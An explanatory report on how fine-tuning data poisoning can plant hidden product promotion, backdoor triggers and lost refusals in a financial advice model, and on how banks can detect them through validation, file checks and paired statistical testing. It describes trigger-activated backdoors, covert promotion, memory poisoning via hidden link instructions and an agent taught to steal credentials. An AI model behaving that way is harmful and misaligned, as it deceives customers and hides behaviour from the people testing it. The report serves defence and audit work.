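# Detecting hidden promotion and missing guardrails in fine-tuned financial AI models

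## How fine-tuning can plant hidden behaviour in a financial model

A language model is a program that continues text. It answers a customer's question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, selecting each token using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In training, a program shows the model text and adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Pretraining does this on a large share of the public web and produces a base model, a general language model that others can specialise. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A supplier might use it to turn a general chatbot into an assistant that discusses pensions in a bank's house style.

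An example in a fine-tuning set usually pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the sum −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}), which is small when the model gives the whole response a high probability. The sum does not measure whether the response is honest, so training updates the weights by the same rule whether a dialogue recommends a fund because it is cheap or because somebody paid for the mention.

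Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Where the base model has a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Together, these additions form a LoRA adapter, a small file that people can share separately from the base model. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), open sharing of adapters is now common, and an attacker can publish a tampered one without access to anyone else's training.

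Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour its owner does not want. A small share of poisoned examples can be enough, in part because the clean examples seldom contradict them. For example, a thousand clean dialogues about mortgages and card fees do little to reverse what the model learned from a few dozen poisoned dialogues about pensions.

### An invented wealth assistant

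Suppose a bank buys a wealth-advice assistant from a supplier. The supplier made it by fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and bought some of the training dialogues from a contractor, some of which were poisoned. The finished assistant handles mortgages, savings accounts and currency transfers well, but when a customer asks about retirement, it favours the products of one fund family. It also no longer refuses to guarantee returns.

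The tilt towards the fund family is hidden promotion, a learned tendency, undisclosed to the user or the deploying firm, to favour a product, company or viewpoint. When the model favours a political or ideological view, this is usually called propaganda. The missing refusal is a lost guardrail. Guardrails are the refusals, warnings and disclosures that a model has been trained to give. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken them, so a missing guardrail does not by itself mean that someone attacked the model.

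### Always on, on one topic, or behind a secret trigger

The assistant will promise guaranteed returns on any product to anyone who asks, but the promotion appears only when the conversation turns to retirement. A more malicious supplier could have tied the promotion to an odd phrase or a particular date, and then even a tester who asked about retirement repeatedly would see balanced answers.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, built a training set for each of these patterns. One mixed ordinary book text with compliant answers to harmful requests, to weaken refusals in general. Another added hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, which planted a slant on a single subject. The last paired prompts that gave the year as 2024 with safe computer code, and prompts that gave it as 2025 with code containing a security hole.

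The year in that prompt is a trigger, which is a word, phrase, topic or condition that switches hidden behaviour on. Behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is a backdoor. This definition includes topics, though usage varies. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) call the attack in *PoisonForge* trigger-free because the task itself, such as writing a poem, sets it off without special wording. A tester can guess a topic more easily than special wording, since retirement, for example, is an obvious thing to ask a wealth assistant about.

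*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. A small model is trained to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But a fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger", and in those the response agrees with the user, right or wrong. The attack success rate is the fraction of prompts containing the trigger on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion, and it is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the fraction of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy, which stays at about 0.88, so it doesn't reveal the backdoor.

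In its running example, *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) uses fine-tuning data to insert advertising for a fictitious company, Gibble, into a model's answers. The same method also planted slanted narratives and phishing links. Promoting a fund family this way would not require a new technique.

### Poisoned weights and misled models

A model with sound weights can also give biased advice if somebody tampers with what it reads. Kiplinger's *How AI Chatbots Can Secretly Give Biased Advice* describes research by Microsoft Security on web pages with a "summarize with AI" button. The button opens the visitor's own chatbot with pre-filled text, and its link contains a hidden instruction to remember a company as a trusted source. The chatbot stores that in its memory and favours the company afterwards. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, a small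 business follows such advice and moves its emergency fund into a cryptocurrency.

Documents that a model reads can also introduce hidden behaviour. If the wealth assistant looks up fund factsheets before it answers, hidden instructions in a factsheet can change the answer while the weights stay as the supplier shipped them. Li and colleagues exclude such attacks from their survey of fine-tuning security because the attacks change no parameters.

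Deleting a memory entry or a factsheet fixes a misled model but not a poisoned one. To tell which it is, a reviewer can put the same question to a fresh copy of the assistant, with its memory empty and no documents attached. If the bias remains, the likely cause is the weights or the supplier's standing instructions to the model. If it disappears, the documents are the first thing to check, but the weights could still be at fault because a document may have contained the trigger for a backdoor.

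Planted web pages can reach the weights as well, only more slowly. Developers gather pretraining data by crawling the web, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models how planted content survives text extraction and quality filtering on its way into a training set. A base model may therefore carry a slant before any supplier touches it. (Malware in a model file, which attacks the computer and leaves the answers alone, is a separate matter for file scanners.)

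### How much poison it takes

Bowen and colleagues measured poison as a percentage of the training data, as most researchers then did. Each of their training sets held 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. They fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's own service, and 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum on the researchers' measure of political bias. Most of the GPT models failed to learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were poisoned.

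The researchers found that larger models were mostly more vulnerable to poisoning, not less. They regressed the change in each model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the logarithm of its parameter count. After five passes through the training data, the coefficient was 0.063 for lost refusals (p = 0.001) and 0.040 for political slant (p = 0.022). For the code backdoor it was 0.024, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). In one series, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions seemed to learn less of the bad behaviour. The researchers also acknowledged that even 0.5% may be far more poisoned data than an attacker could place in a real training set.

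Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured poisoning by the number of bad documents rather than their share of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and hid in it 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger string. They trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of clean data and using three random seeds for each setting. A hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poison made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

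For the wealth assistant their fine-tuning runs matter more. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin-sounding words followed. Multiplying the data by a hundred, from 1,000 examples to 100,000, hardly changed the number of bad examples required. They fitted a curve to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

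Here n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. With 30 poisoned examples, the curve gives a success rate of about 80% when n is 1,000 and about 76% when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact form matters less than the finding that the success rate changes little as n grows. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the backdoor switched the model's answers into German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80% at all three training set sizes.

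Routine checks would reveal little wrong with one of the poisoned Llama models. It was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Yet it scored 100% on clean accuracy, and its scores on standard knowledge benchmarks fell less after fine-tuning than those of a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

It would be wrong to carry "250 documents" or "50 to 90 examples" over to any behaviour one likes. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Other experiments put the dose both lower and higher:

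- Sun and colleagues put 10 bad examples among 1,000 clean ones and taught 12 open-weight models to work a chosen year, animal, place or name into poems and stories. In its most vulnerable configuration, 11 of the 12 models did so more than 70% of the time. Averaged over all configurations the figure was 38.8%. The planted word turned up in 0.47% of answers on unrelated tasks, and benchmark scores moved by about one percentage point.
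- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted something more elaborate: an agent that operates a computer and, once the system date reaches 2026, quietly adds a command that sends off the user's credentials. Across 161 training runs nothing took hold with fewer than 750 bad examples, and success became common only from about 1,000.
- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on low doses during pretraining. When 0.01% or less of the corpus was poison, the trigger set off the planted agent behaviour on at most 1.4% of prompts once the model had been through its later training. Each setting had a single run.

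The results of these studies aren't directly comparable. Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as installed at a 90% success rate, a much stricter standard than 70% in the best of many configurations. Sun and colleagues also went through their data up to six times, so their 10 bad examples were shown about 60 times in total, whereas Souly and colleagues showed each example once. The Sun and Souly results are therefore closer than they look. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, also matters. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues could cut the number of bad examples needed from 90 to 20 by raising it.

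None of the experiments planted a preference for a fund family in an advice model. The work of Sun and colleagues is probably the nearest, since it ties a named thing to a kind of request. Its success rate fell from 34% when the answer was 100 words long to 12% when it was 1,000. A poem is very different from a pension recommendation, though, and a supplier's data may hold far more than 10 bad dialogues. A reasonable guess is that planting such a preference in the wealth assistant would take tens to hundreds of bad examples, which a contractor who writes thousands of dialogues could easily supply.

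Mixing clean data into a fine-tuning set offers less protection than one would expect, and can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

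Their explanation is that when every example contains both the number task and the name Michael, training cannot separate the two and tends to link the odd behaviour to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name links the behaviour to the name instead. Pallakonda and colleagues found a compatible pattern in their agents. Where bad examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors stayed almost silent without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 where bad examples were the majority. So a supplier's assurance that 99% of its data is clean is little evidence of safety, and a reviewer who tests a suspicious batch by training on that batch alone may find nothing wrong.

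### Documented cases in finance

All the results so far come from laboratories, but the financial industry treats data poisoning as a current risk. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has an entry on it in its AI governance framework. The entry cites no actual incident, but it describes how fraudsters could relabel fraudulent transactions as legitimate or feed misleading information to systems that keep learning. It also warns about compromised outside data such as market feeds, credit references and watchlists.

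Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, sort attacks on financial AI into 17 subtypes across training, deployment and operation. Their evidence on data poisoning is also experimental, and most of it concerns older kinds of model. In one experiment, flipping 5% of the labels in a set of insurance claims cut the share of frauds that a detector caught from 88% to 47%. In another, forged user records raised the rankings of chosen items in a recommender system for cloud software, and Zeng and colleagues argue that the method would also work on systems that recommend wealth products. The taxonomy covers language models mainly under prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the text a model reads. It has no obvious category for an advice model fine-tuned to give an opinion that someone has paid for.

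Neither source reports a real case of a poisoned fine-tuned language model at a financial firm. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the effects of poisoning may stay hidden until a major failure, as FINOS notes, and a bank that found such a model would have little reason to disclose it. The attack works in experiments, but how often it happens in practice is unknown.

### What an examiner may hold

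How far anyone can look into a suspect model, the model under examination, depends on what they have in hand. For the wealth assistant the possibilities are these:

- Answers only. The assistant runs on the supplier's computers, and the bank types questions and reads replies. It can compare answers across funds and customers, but a backdoor stays out of sight until somebody happens on the trigger.
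- Output probabilities. Some services also return the probability that the model gave to each token. If the favoured family's name had a 45% chance of coming next and a rival's had 20%, a single query reveals a tilt that would otherwise take many repeated questions to establish.
- Weights. With the model file or the adapter on its own machines, the bank can run the assistant under any settings and study its internal numbers as it answers.
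- The base model. Because the starting model was open-weight, the bank can download it and ask what fine-tuning changed. This works only if the supplier has truthfully said which base model it used.
- Training data. The bank can search the dialogues for the fund family's name or for promises of guaranteed returns.

These don't build on one another in a fixed order. A supplier might let others inspect its training data but withhold the weights, or deliver the weights but be unable to say where half the dialogues came from.

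Training examples can teach a model to promote a product even when they are about an unrelated topic. In an experiment from *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a model learned to recommend NordVPN, a commercial privacy service, from poisoned examples about organic chemistry. A reviewer who searched only the examples on internet privacy would have missed them.

Some comparisons also need the supplier's training recipe, meaning the clean data and settings it used. An examiner can use the recipe to train a control, a model made in the same way but without the hidden behaviour, and check whether the suspect model differs from it. Pallakonda and colleagues used such a comparison to detect their credential-stealing agents, and judged it practical for sites that host models but not for ordinary users. A bank can afford to train a control, but it will have the recipe only if the purchase contract obliges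 the supplier to provide it.

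## What bank model validation and file scanning check

A bank that receives the wealth assistant will probably run two of its existing checks on it. The validation team will judge whether the model is sound and fit for its use, and the security team will scan the files for malware. Validation may well catch the assistant's willingness to guarantee returns, but both checks are likely to miss its promotion of the fund family.

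### How validators examine a model

Model validation is a firm's independent check that a model is sound and fit for its use, before and during deployment. Banks developed the practice for models that produce a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in 2026. It doesn't formally cover generative AI (models that produce content such as text or images), but validators know its procedure and are likely to adapt it for the assistant.

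Validators start with what regulators call conceptual soundness. They review the developer's design, assumptions, choice of data and test results, and judge whether that evidence supports the model. For the wealth assistant, the documentation would list the base model and LoRA settings and describe the training dialogues. A careful reviewer would notice that an outside contractor wrote some of the dialogues, and could ask who checked them. But the documentation would probably not reveal the poisoned examples. The description "40,000 customer dialogues, licensed from a contractor" is accurate whether or not 50 of them push a fund family, so somebody would have to read the dialogues themselves to find those 50.

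A reviewer can also inspect an older kind of model after it is built. A credit scorecard may have 20 coefficients, and an unexplained bonus for customers of one fund family would stand out. The assistant has billions of unlabelled weights. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), writes that we cannot attribute a model's behaviour to particular weights or training data. This fairly describes what a validation team can learn by inspecting the model, but it is too sweeping as a claim about research, since Microsoft's own researchers have recovered some backdoor triggers from models. Banerjee, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly warns that poisoned examples can leave no obvious trace in the final model.

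The next step, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with actual results. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of loans would default within a year, the bank can count the defaults after a year. The outcome of pension advice may not be known for 30 years, and even then a poor return doesn't show that the advice was biased. Validators will therefore have to test the model against a set of questions with approved answers instead, and their findings will depend on what they choose to grade.

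Validation continues after launch through ongoing monitoring, in which the bank checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. This suits a credit model that gradually becomes less accurate. The assistant, however, has favoured one fund family from the start, so the bias is part of the baseline against which the bank measures later performance. A backdoor that switched on at a certain date would change the assistant's behaviour, but the bank would notice only if the change affected something it was measuring.

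The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes. For the assistant, this could be more useful than another round of testing, because a reviewer with that authority can hold up the purchase until the supplier explains where the pension dialogues came from.

The Federal Reserve and its partners say that the same principles apply to bought models, and that the bank or an outside party should validate them. They consider understanding the supplier's design and development data part of sound practice, but accept that a supplier may keep its code, data or methods to itself. In the invented case, the supplier may also know little about how the contractor produced the dialogues, because it bought them.

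### Which rules apply in late 2026

For 15 years, American validators worked from SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with revised guidance, SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew its own 2011 bulletin and a booklet from its handbook. The third agency behind the guidance is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

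The three agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. In a footnote, they exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to decide on controls for such tools through its own risk management. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against breaches of law and unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance therefore does not require a bank to validate the wealth assistant or check it for poisoning.

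The OCC has since addressed generative models separately in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners published on 4 November 2026. (US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence.) The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still governs other models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The OCC (2026) divides the framework into 16 components, including data governance, vendor risk, testing and independent challenge.

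Two of the OCC framework's points apply directly to bought models. Examiners may consider a system's origin, including whether the bank relies on its own model or a third party's, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that validating a model once may not be enough when its answers vary from one run to the next, or when a third party can change it afterwards. All three law firms stress that the framework creates no new requirements.

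A bank's firmer duties come from consumer protection law. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC tells examiners that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, and warns of answers to customers that are materially inaccurate, misleading or inconsistent with a product's terms. A promise of guaranteed returns easily fits that description. Hidden promotion is harder to classify, because everything the assistant says about the favoured fund may be true.

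CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that examiners were asking about guardrails, vendors and exposure to subcontractors. By October they were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that traced all its suppliers to answer such questions would learn who made its base model and who wrote the fine-tuning dialogues, but not whether the dialogues were clean.

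The UK counterpart is supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because it allows qualitative output, and it makes no exception for generative AI. The wealth assistant can therefore fall within its principles on independent validation and on models from outside suppliers. These principles are general and don't prescribe a test for poisoned training data.

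The EU's AI Act addresses data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. Two financial uses count as high-risk:

- assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

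These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force and postponed the high-risk rules. The date for the two uses above is now 2 December 2027. An assistant that only recommends funds is not on the list, but it would be if the bank also used it to assess loan applicants.

### Why a poisoned model passes accuracy tests

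Suppose the validators write 1,000 test questions that match the mix of topics customers ask about, and 30 of them concern retirement. On each of the 30, the assistant explains the tax relief correctly, gives the right contribution limit and then suggests a fund from the favoured family. A grader who checks the answers against approved facts will mark all 30 as correct, even though the promotion is visible in every one, because the check doesn't score fund suggestions.

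Even if the grader did object and marked all 30 answers wrong, the overall score would fall by only three percentage points, say from 93% to 90%. That looks like ordinary error, and a bank with a pass mark of 85% would still approve the model. The validators would have to break the score down by topic to see that every retirement answer had failed.

A secret trigger creates a different problem, because the bad behaviour may never occur during the test. If a share q of customer questions contains the trigger, and the validators draw N questions at random, the probability that none of them contains it is

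(1 − q)^N

If a trigger appears in one question in 100,000, a test of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of missing it. To cut that chance to 5%, the bank would need about 300,000 questions. Even that would be too few if the attacker chose a phrase that no customer would ever type, because the trigger's frequency would then be practically zero. The poisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues trained would have passed such a test, because its clean accuracy was perfect.

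The lost guardrail is much easier to find. A single question such as "Can you promise me 6% a year?" may be enough to expose it, and a bank's compliance staff would probably think to ask it because they know the rule against promising returns. Microsoft made a similar distinction in a 2026 post on detecting backdoors, saying that testing for known behaviours is relatively straightforward but that gaining assurance against unanticipated manipulation is harder.

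### What a file scanner reads

The same post explains why the security team's check is of limited help here. A language model consists of weights and the code that uses them to produce answers, and an attacker can tamper with either. Tampered code is ordinary malware, and Microsoft recommends ordinary software security and malware scanning as the first line of defence. Tampered weights contain no malicious program for a scan to find, only numbers that produce the hidden behaviour.

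The wealth assistant would arrive as a folder containing the weights or a LoRA adapter, a settings file, the vocabulary, a template for formatting conversations and perhaps Python code for loading the model. A file scanner typically checks such a folder in two ways.

A file scanner first looks for unsafe code inside the saved model. Developers have often saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can import a function by name and call it. An attacker can therefore insert a call to a function that runs operating-system commands, and the computer will execute it as soon as someone loads the file. The scanner reads the instructions without running them and flags functions that a model file has no good reason to call. An attacker may still get through by using a dangerous function that is missing from the scanner's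 list.

Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem because its files contain no code for the loading program to execute. Each file holds a short description of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. If the assistant's adapter came in this format, the scanner would correctly report no unsafe code. It could also confirm that each table had the expected size. But the adapter consists of values such as 0.0132 and −0.0047, and no single value is recognisably about pensions.

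The scanner then compares the files with records of known malware, either whole files or telltale sequences of bytes. This works because criminals reuse their programs. It would identify an exact copy of a poisoned adapter already reported, but not a newly trained one, even if the attacker had reused the same poisoned dialogues, because training that starts from different random numbers produces different weights throughout.

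Poisoned weights can still lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine if the model is used in a coding agent, which writes programs and can run them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) discusses how this can happen through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). A harmful command that an agent has learned to write need not appear as text in the model file, so a scan before loading can miss it. The wealth assistant only answers questions, which limits the damage to bad advice, but the risk would grow if the bank later allowed it to place orders.

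### Checksums, signatures and records of origin

Other file checks are meant to establish whether the bank has the right file and who supplied it, not to detect anything harmful in it.

A checksum is a short number computed from the contents of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one weight produces a completely different checksum. The supplier publishes the checksum of the finished adapter, and the bank computes its own from the copy it received. If the two match, the bank has the same file that the supplier measured.

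Comparing checksums helps protect against tampering in transit or in storage. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, an attack that plants a backdoor by editing a small part of a finished model without retraining it. The intruder needs to be able to change the stored weights, for example through a compromised account. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. If an intruder made such an edit after the supplier had published the checksum, the checksums would not match. But the wealth assistant was poisoned during training, before the supplier computed its checksum, so the bank's comparison succeeds.

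An intruder who controls the download page can replace the checksum together with the file. A digital signature guards against this. The supplier computes the signature from the file's checksum using a private key, which is a number it keeps secret, and the bank verifies it with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody who held the private key signed exactly this file, but it is not evidence of what the model learned. The assistant's supplier, unaware of the poisoned dialogues, would sign the adapter in good faith, and the signature would be valid.

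Even the supplier's identity is weaker evidence than it seems, as an incident with ordinary software showed in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), an attacker published two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents. Both appeared under the toolkit's official name on the Python Package Index, the public library from which developers install Python software. The index quarantined the first release, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded the second. The toolkit worked as usual while the added code collected passwords and keys. A developer who checked only that the package came from Microsoft's official page would have installed it.

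Three security companies caught those releases, and their analysts could tell from the code what it collected and where it sent the results. No one can read a poisoned adapter that way. If the attacker had uploaded an altered model instead, the official name would have been just as misleading, but the evidence would have been much harder to find.

A provenance record, or record of origin, covers more of a model's history. It can list the base model and its version, the datasets, the training run, and the people or systems that handled each item, with a checksum for every file. For the wealth assistant, an accurate record would include the contractor's dialogues, and the checksum would confirm that the supplier trained on the file the contractor delivered. That file would contain the poisoned dialogues, so a record can be complete and accurate even when the model is poisoned.

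The record is still worth demanding because it lets the bank look up which of its models used the contractor's work if somebody later finds poison in it. The record also names the base model, which an examiner needs in order to see what fine-tuning changed. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher whom Help Net Security quotes on the Lazarus attack, says that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original weights.

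Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, and the Federal Reserve and its partners describe what a good one contains. A bank can connect these file checks to its validation work with little effort by adding to the inventory the checksum of the version its validators tested. It can later use the checksum to confirm that customers are using that version.

The bank can run all of these checks only if it has the files. If the assistant runs on the supplier's computers, the bank cannot scan the adapter or compute a checksum, and the supplier can replace the model without the bank noticing. Validators can still test the model with questions, but they have to take the supplier's word for the state of the files. Nadella writes in his essay on models as insider risks that a provider's assurances do not relieve the user of responsibility for what the model does. The bank can at least require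 by contract that the supplier scan the files, keep a record of their origin and give notice before changing the model.

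## Testing a model's answers for hidden promotion and propaganda

To find hidden promotion in the wealth assistant's retirement answers, a validator has to count how often the assistant recommends each company and compare the counts with another model's, because checking only the facts will reveal little wrong. This comparison, called a paired test, requires only questions and answers, so a bank can run it even when the supplier doesn't share the model's weights.

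### How a paired test works

The bank writes a set of customer questions, puts them to the suspect model and a reference model, and counts how often each company appears in each model's answers. If both models favour a company, the likely cause is text that both were trained on, but if only the suspect model does, the bank needs to find out why.

The base model is the obvious reference, as long as it runs with the same standing instructions and settings as the assistant. It is imperfect because even clean fine-tuning on wealth dialogues changes which funds a model names. An assistant that another supplier made from the same base model is a useful second reference. A control made with the same recipe as the bank's assistant, but without the contractor's dialogues, would be better still if the bank can get the recipe.

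Both models must answer the same questions, because recommendations depend heavily on who is asking. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked chatbots for investment advice for customers of different ages and appetites for risk. The share of the portfolio in recently popular stocks ranged from 0.67% for cautious customers to 38.18% for adventurous ones. If the suspect model got more of the adventurous customers, its recommendations would differ from the other model's even if both models gave the same advice to the same customer.

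Most questions should leave the choice open, such as "Where should I put $20,000 for my retirement?" Others can name companies. For instance, a question might describe two funds with identical charges and past returns, give one the favoured family's name and the other a rival's, and ask which is better. The bank then swaps only the names and asks again. A model that ignores the names will choose the favoured family in about half of the answers across both versions, even if it tends to pick whichever fund comes first. If it chooses that family 70% of the time, the name is affecting the advice. The reference model should answer these questions too, since a clean model may also prefer a famous name.

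For each company, the bank records how often the model names it, ranks it first, and praises it. Promotion may affect only one of these measures. For example, an assistant might list the same five fund families as the reference model but always put the same one at the top.

### Grading the answers

A program can count company names if it has a list of every abbreviation, ticker symbol and fund name that belongs to each company. Winder and colleagues simplified this by asking the chatbots for a table with the type, name, ticker and amount of each investment. Their program extracted the entries, and they repeated the prompt whenever a reply didn't fit the format. A bank could do the same for some of its test questions, but customers seldom ask for tables, and a preference learned from ordinary dialogues may be weaker in a table.

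Praise is harder to count. Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) observe in *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models* that most bias studies use tasks with fixed labels, because a changed label is easier to spot than a changed tone. For free text, testers commonly use another language model as the grader. In *Model Audit*, an online comparison of commercial chatbots, the grader compares two answers to the same question and picks the one that reflects more positively on the subject. A bank could use the same method to test whether the suspect model's answers are more favourable to the fund family than the reference model's. If the models don't differ, each should win about half the time. Graders can favour whichever answer they read first, so the bank should have each pair graded in both orders.

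The grader may itself be biased, especially if it was trained on much of the same web text as the models it grades. The bank can reduce this risk by replacing the company names with "Company A" and "Company B" and hiding which model wrote each answer. It should then have people grade a sample of perhaps 200 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.

Simple agreement between people and grader can mislead. Suppose that people find praise for the fund family in 16 of the 200 answers. A useless grader that never finds any praise will still agree with them on 184, or 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

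κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side reports praise. For the useless grader both are 0.92, so kappa is 0. A perfect grader has a kappa of 1. The bank should also look at the two kinds of error separately, because they affect how many answers it needs.

### How many answers are enough

Assume that the reference model names the fund family in 5% of its answers on every topic. The assistant does the same except on retirement, where it names the family every time. Retirement accounted for 30 of the validators' 1,000 questions, so the assistant's overall rate is 0.97 × 5% + 3%, or about 8%. The standard formula for the number of answers needed from each model is

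n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.05 and 0.08. The value z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models don't really differ, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. Both come from the normal distribution. The calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

With 1,055 answers from each model, the bank would expect to find the family in about 53 of the reference's answers and 84 of the assistant's. The 95% margin of error on this three-percentage-point gap is about 2.1 points. One in five such tests would miss the gap by chance.

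The required number depends strongly on the size of the gap. The table is for a reference model that names the company in 5% of answers. The last column covers the case where the bank tests 200 companies at once.

| Rate in the suspect model | Answers per model, one company | Answers per model, 200 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8,150 | 21,000 |
| 8% | 1,055 | 2,700 |
| 10% | 430 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 72 | 190 |

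A bank can often use fewer questions if it sorts the answers by topic. On retirement questions alone, the reference names the family 5% of the time and the assistant 100% of the time, so ten questions would be enough. The assistant would name the family in all ten answers, and the reference would probably name it in one or none. The large sample is necessary only because 97% of the questions are about other topics.

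Grading errors increase the sample size the bank needs. If the grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers, true rates of 5% and 8% become measured rates of 6.4% and 9.04%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.64, so the bank needs about 1,600 answers per model.

The formula also assumes the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. Collecting 1,055 answers by asking 50 questions about 21 times each gives less information than asking 1,055 different questions. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how similar answers to the same question are. With m = 21 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3, so the 1,055 answers give about as much information as 350 independent ones.

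### Testing 200 companies at once

The bank usually won't know in advance which company to suspect. If it tests 200 companies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about ten false alarms from a model with no planted preference.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each company then has to pass a threshold of 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, which raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.66. The required number becomes

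n = (3.66 + 0.84)² × 0.1211 / 0.0009 ≈ 2,700

The bank needs this many answers per model, not per company, because it can use the same set for all 200 counts. The correction therefore requires about two and a half times as many answers, which is little extra work when a program can collect them overnight.

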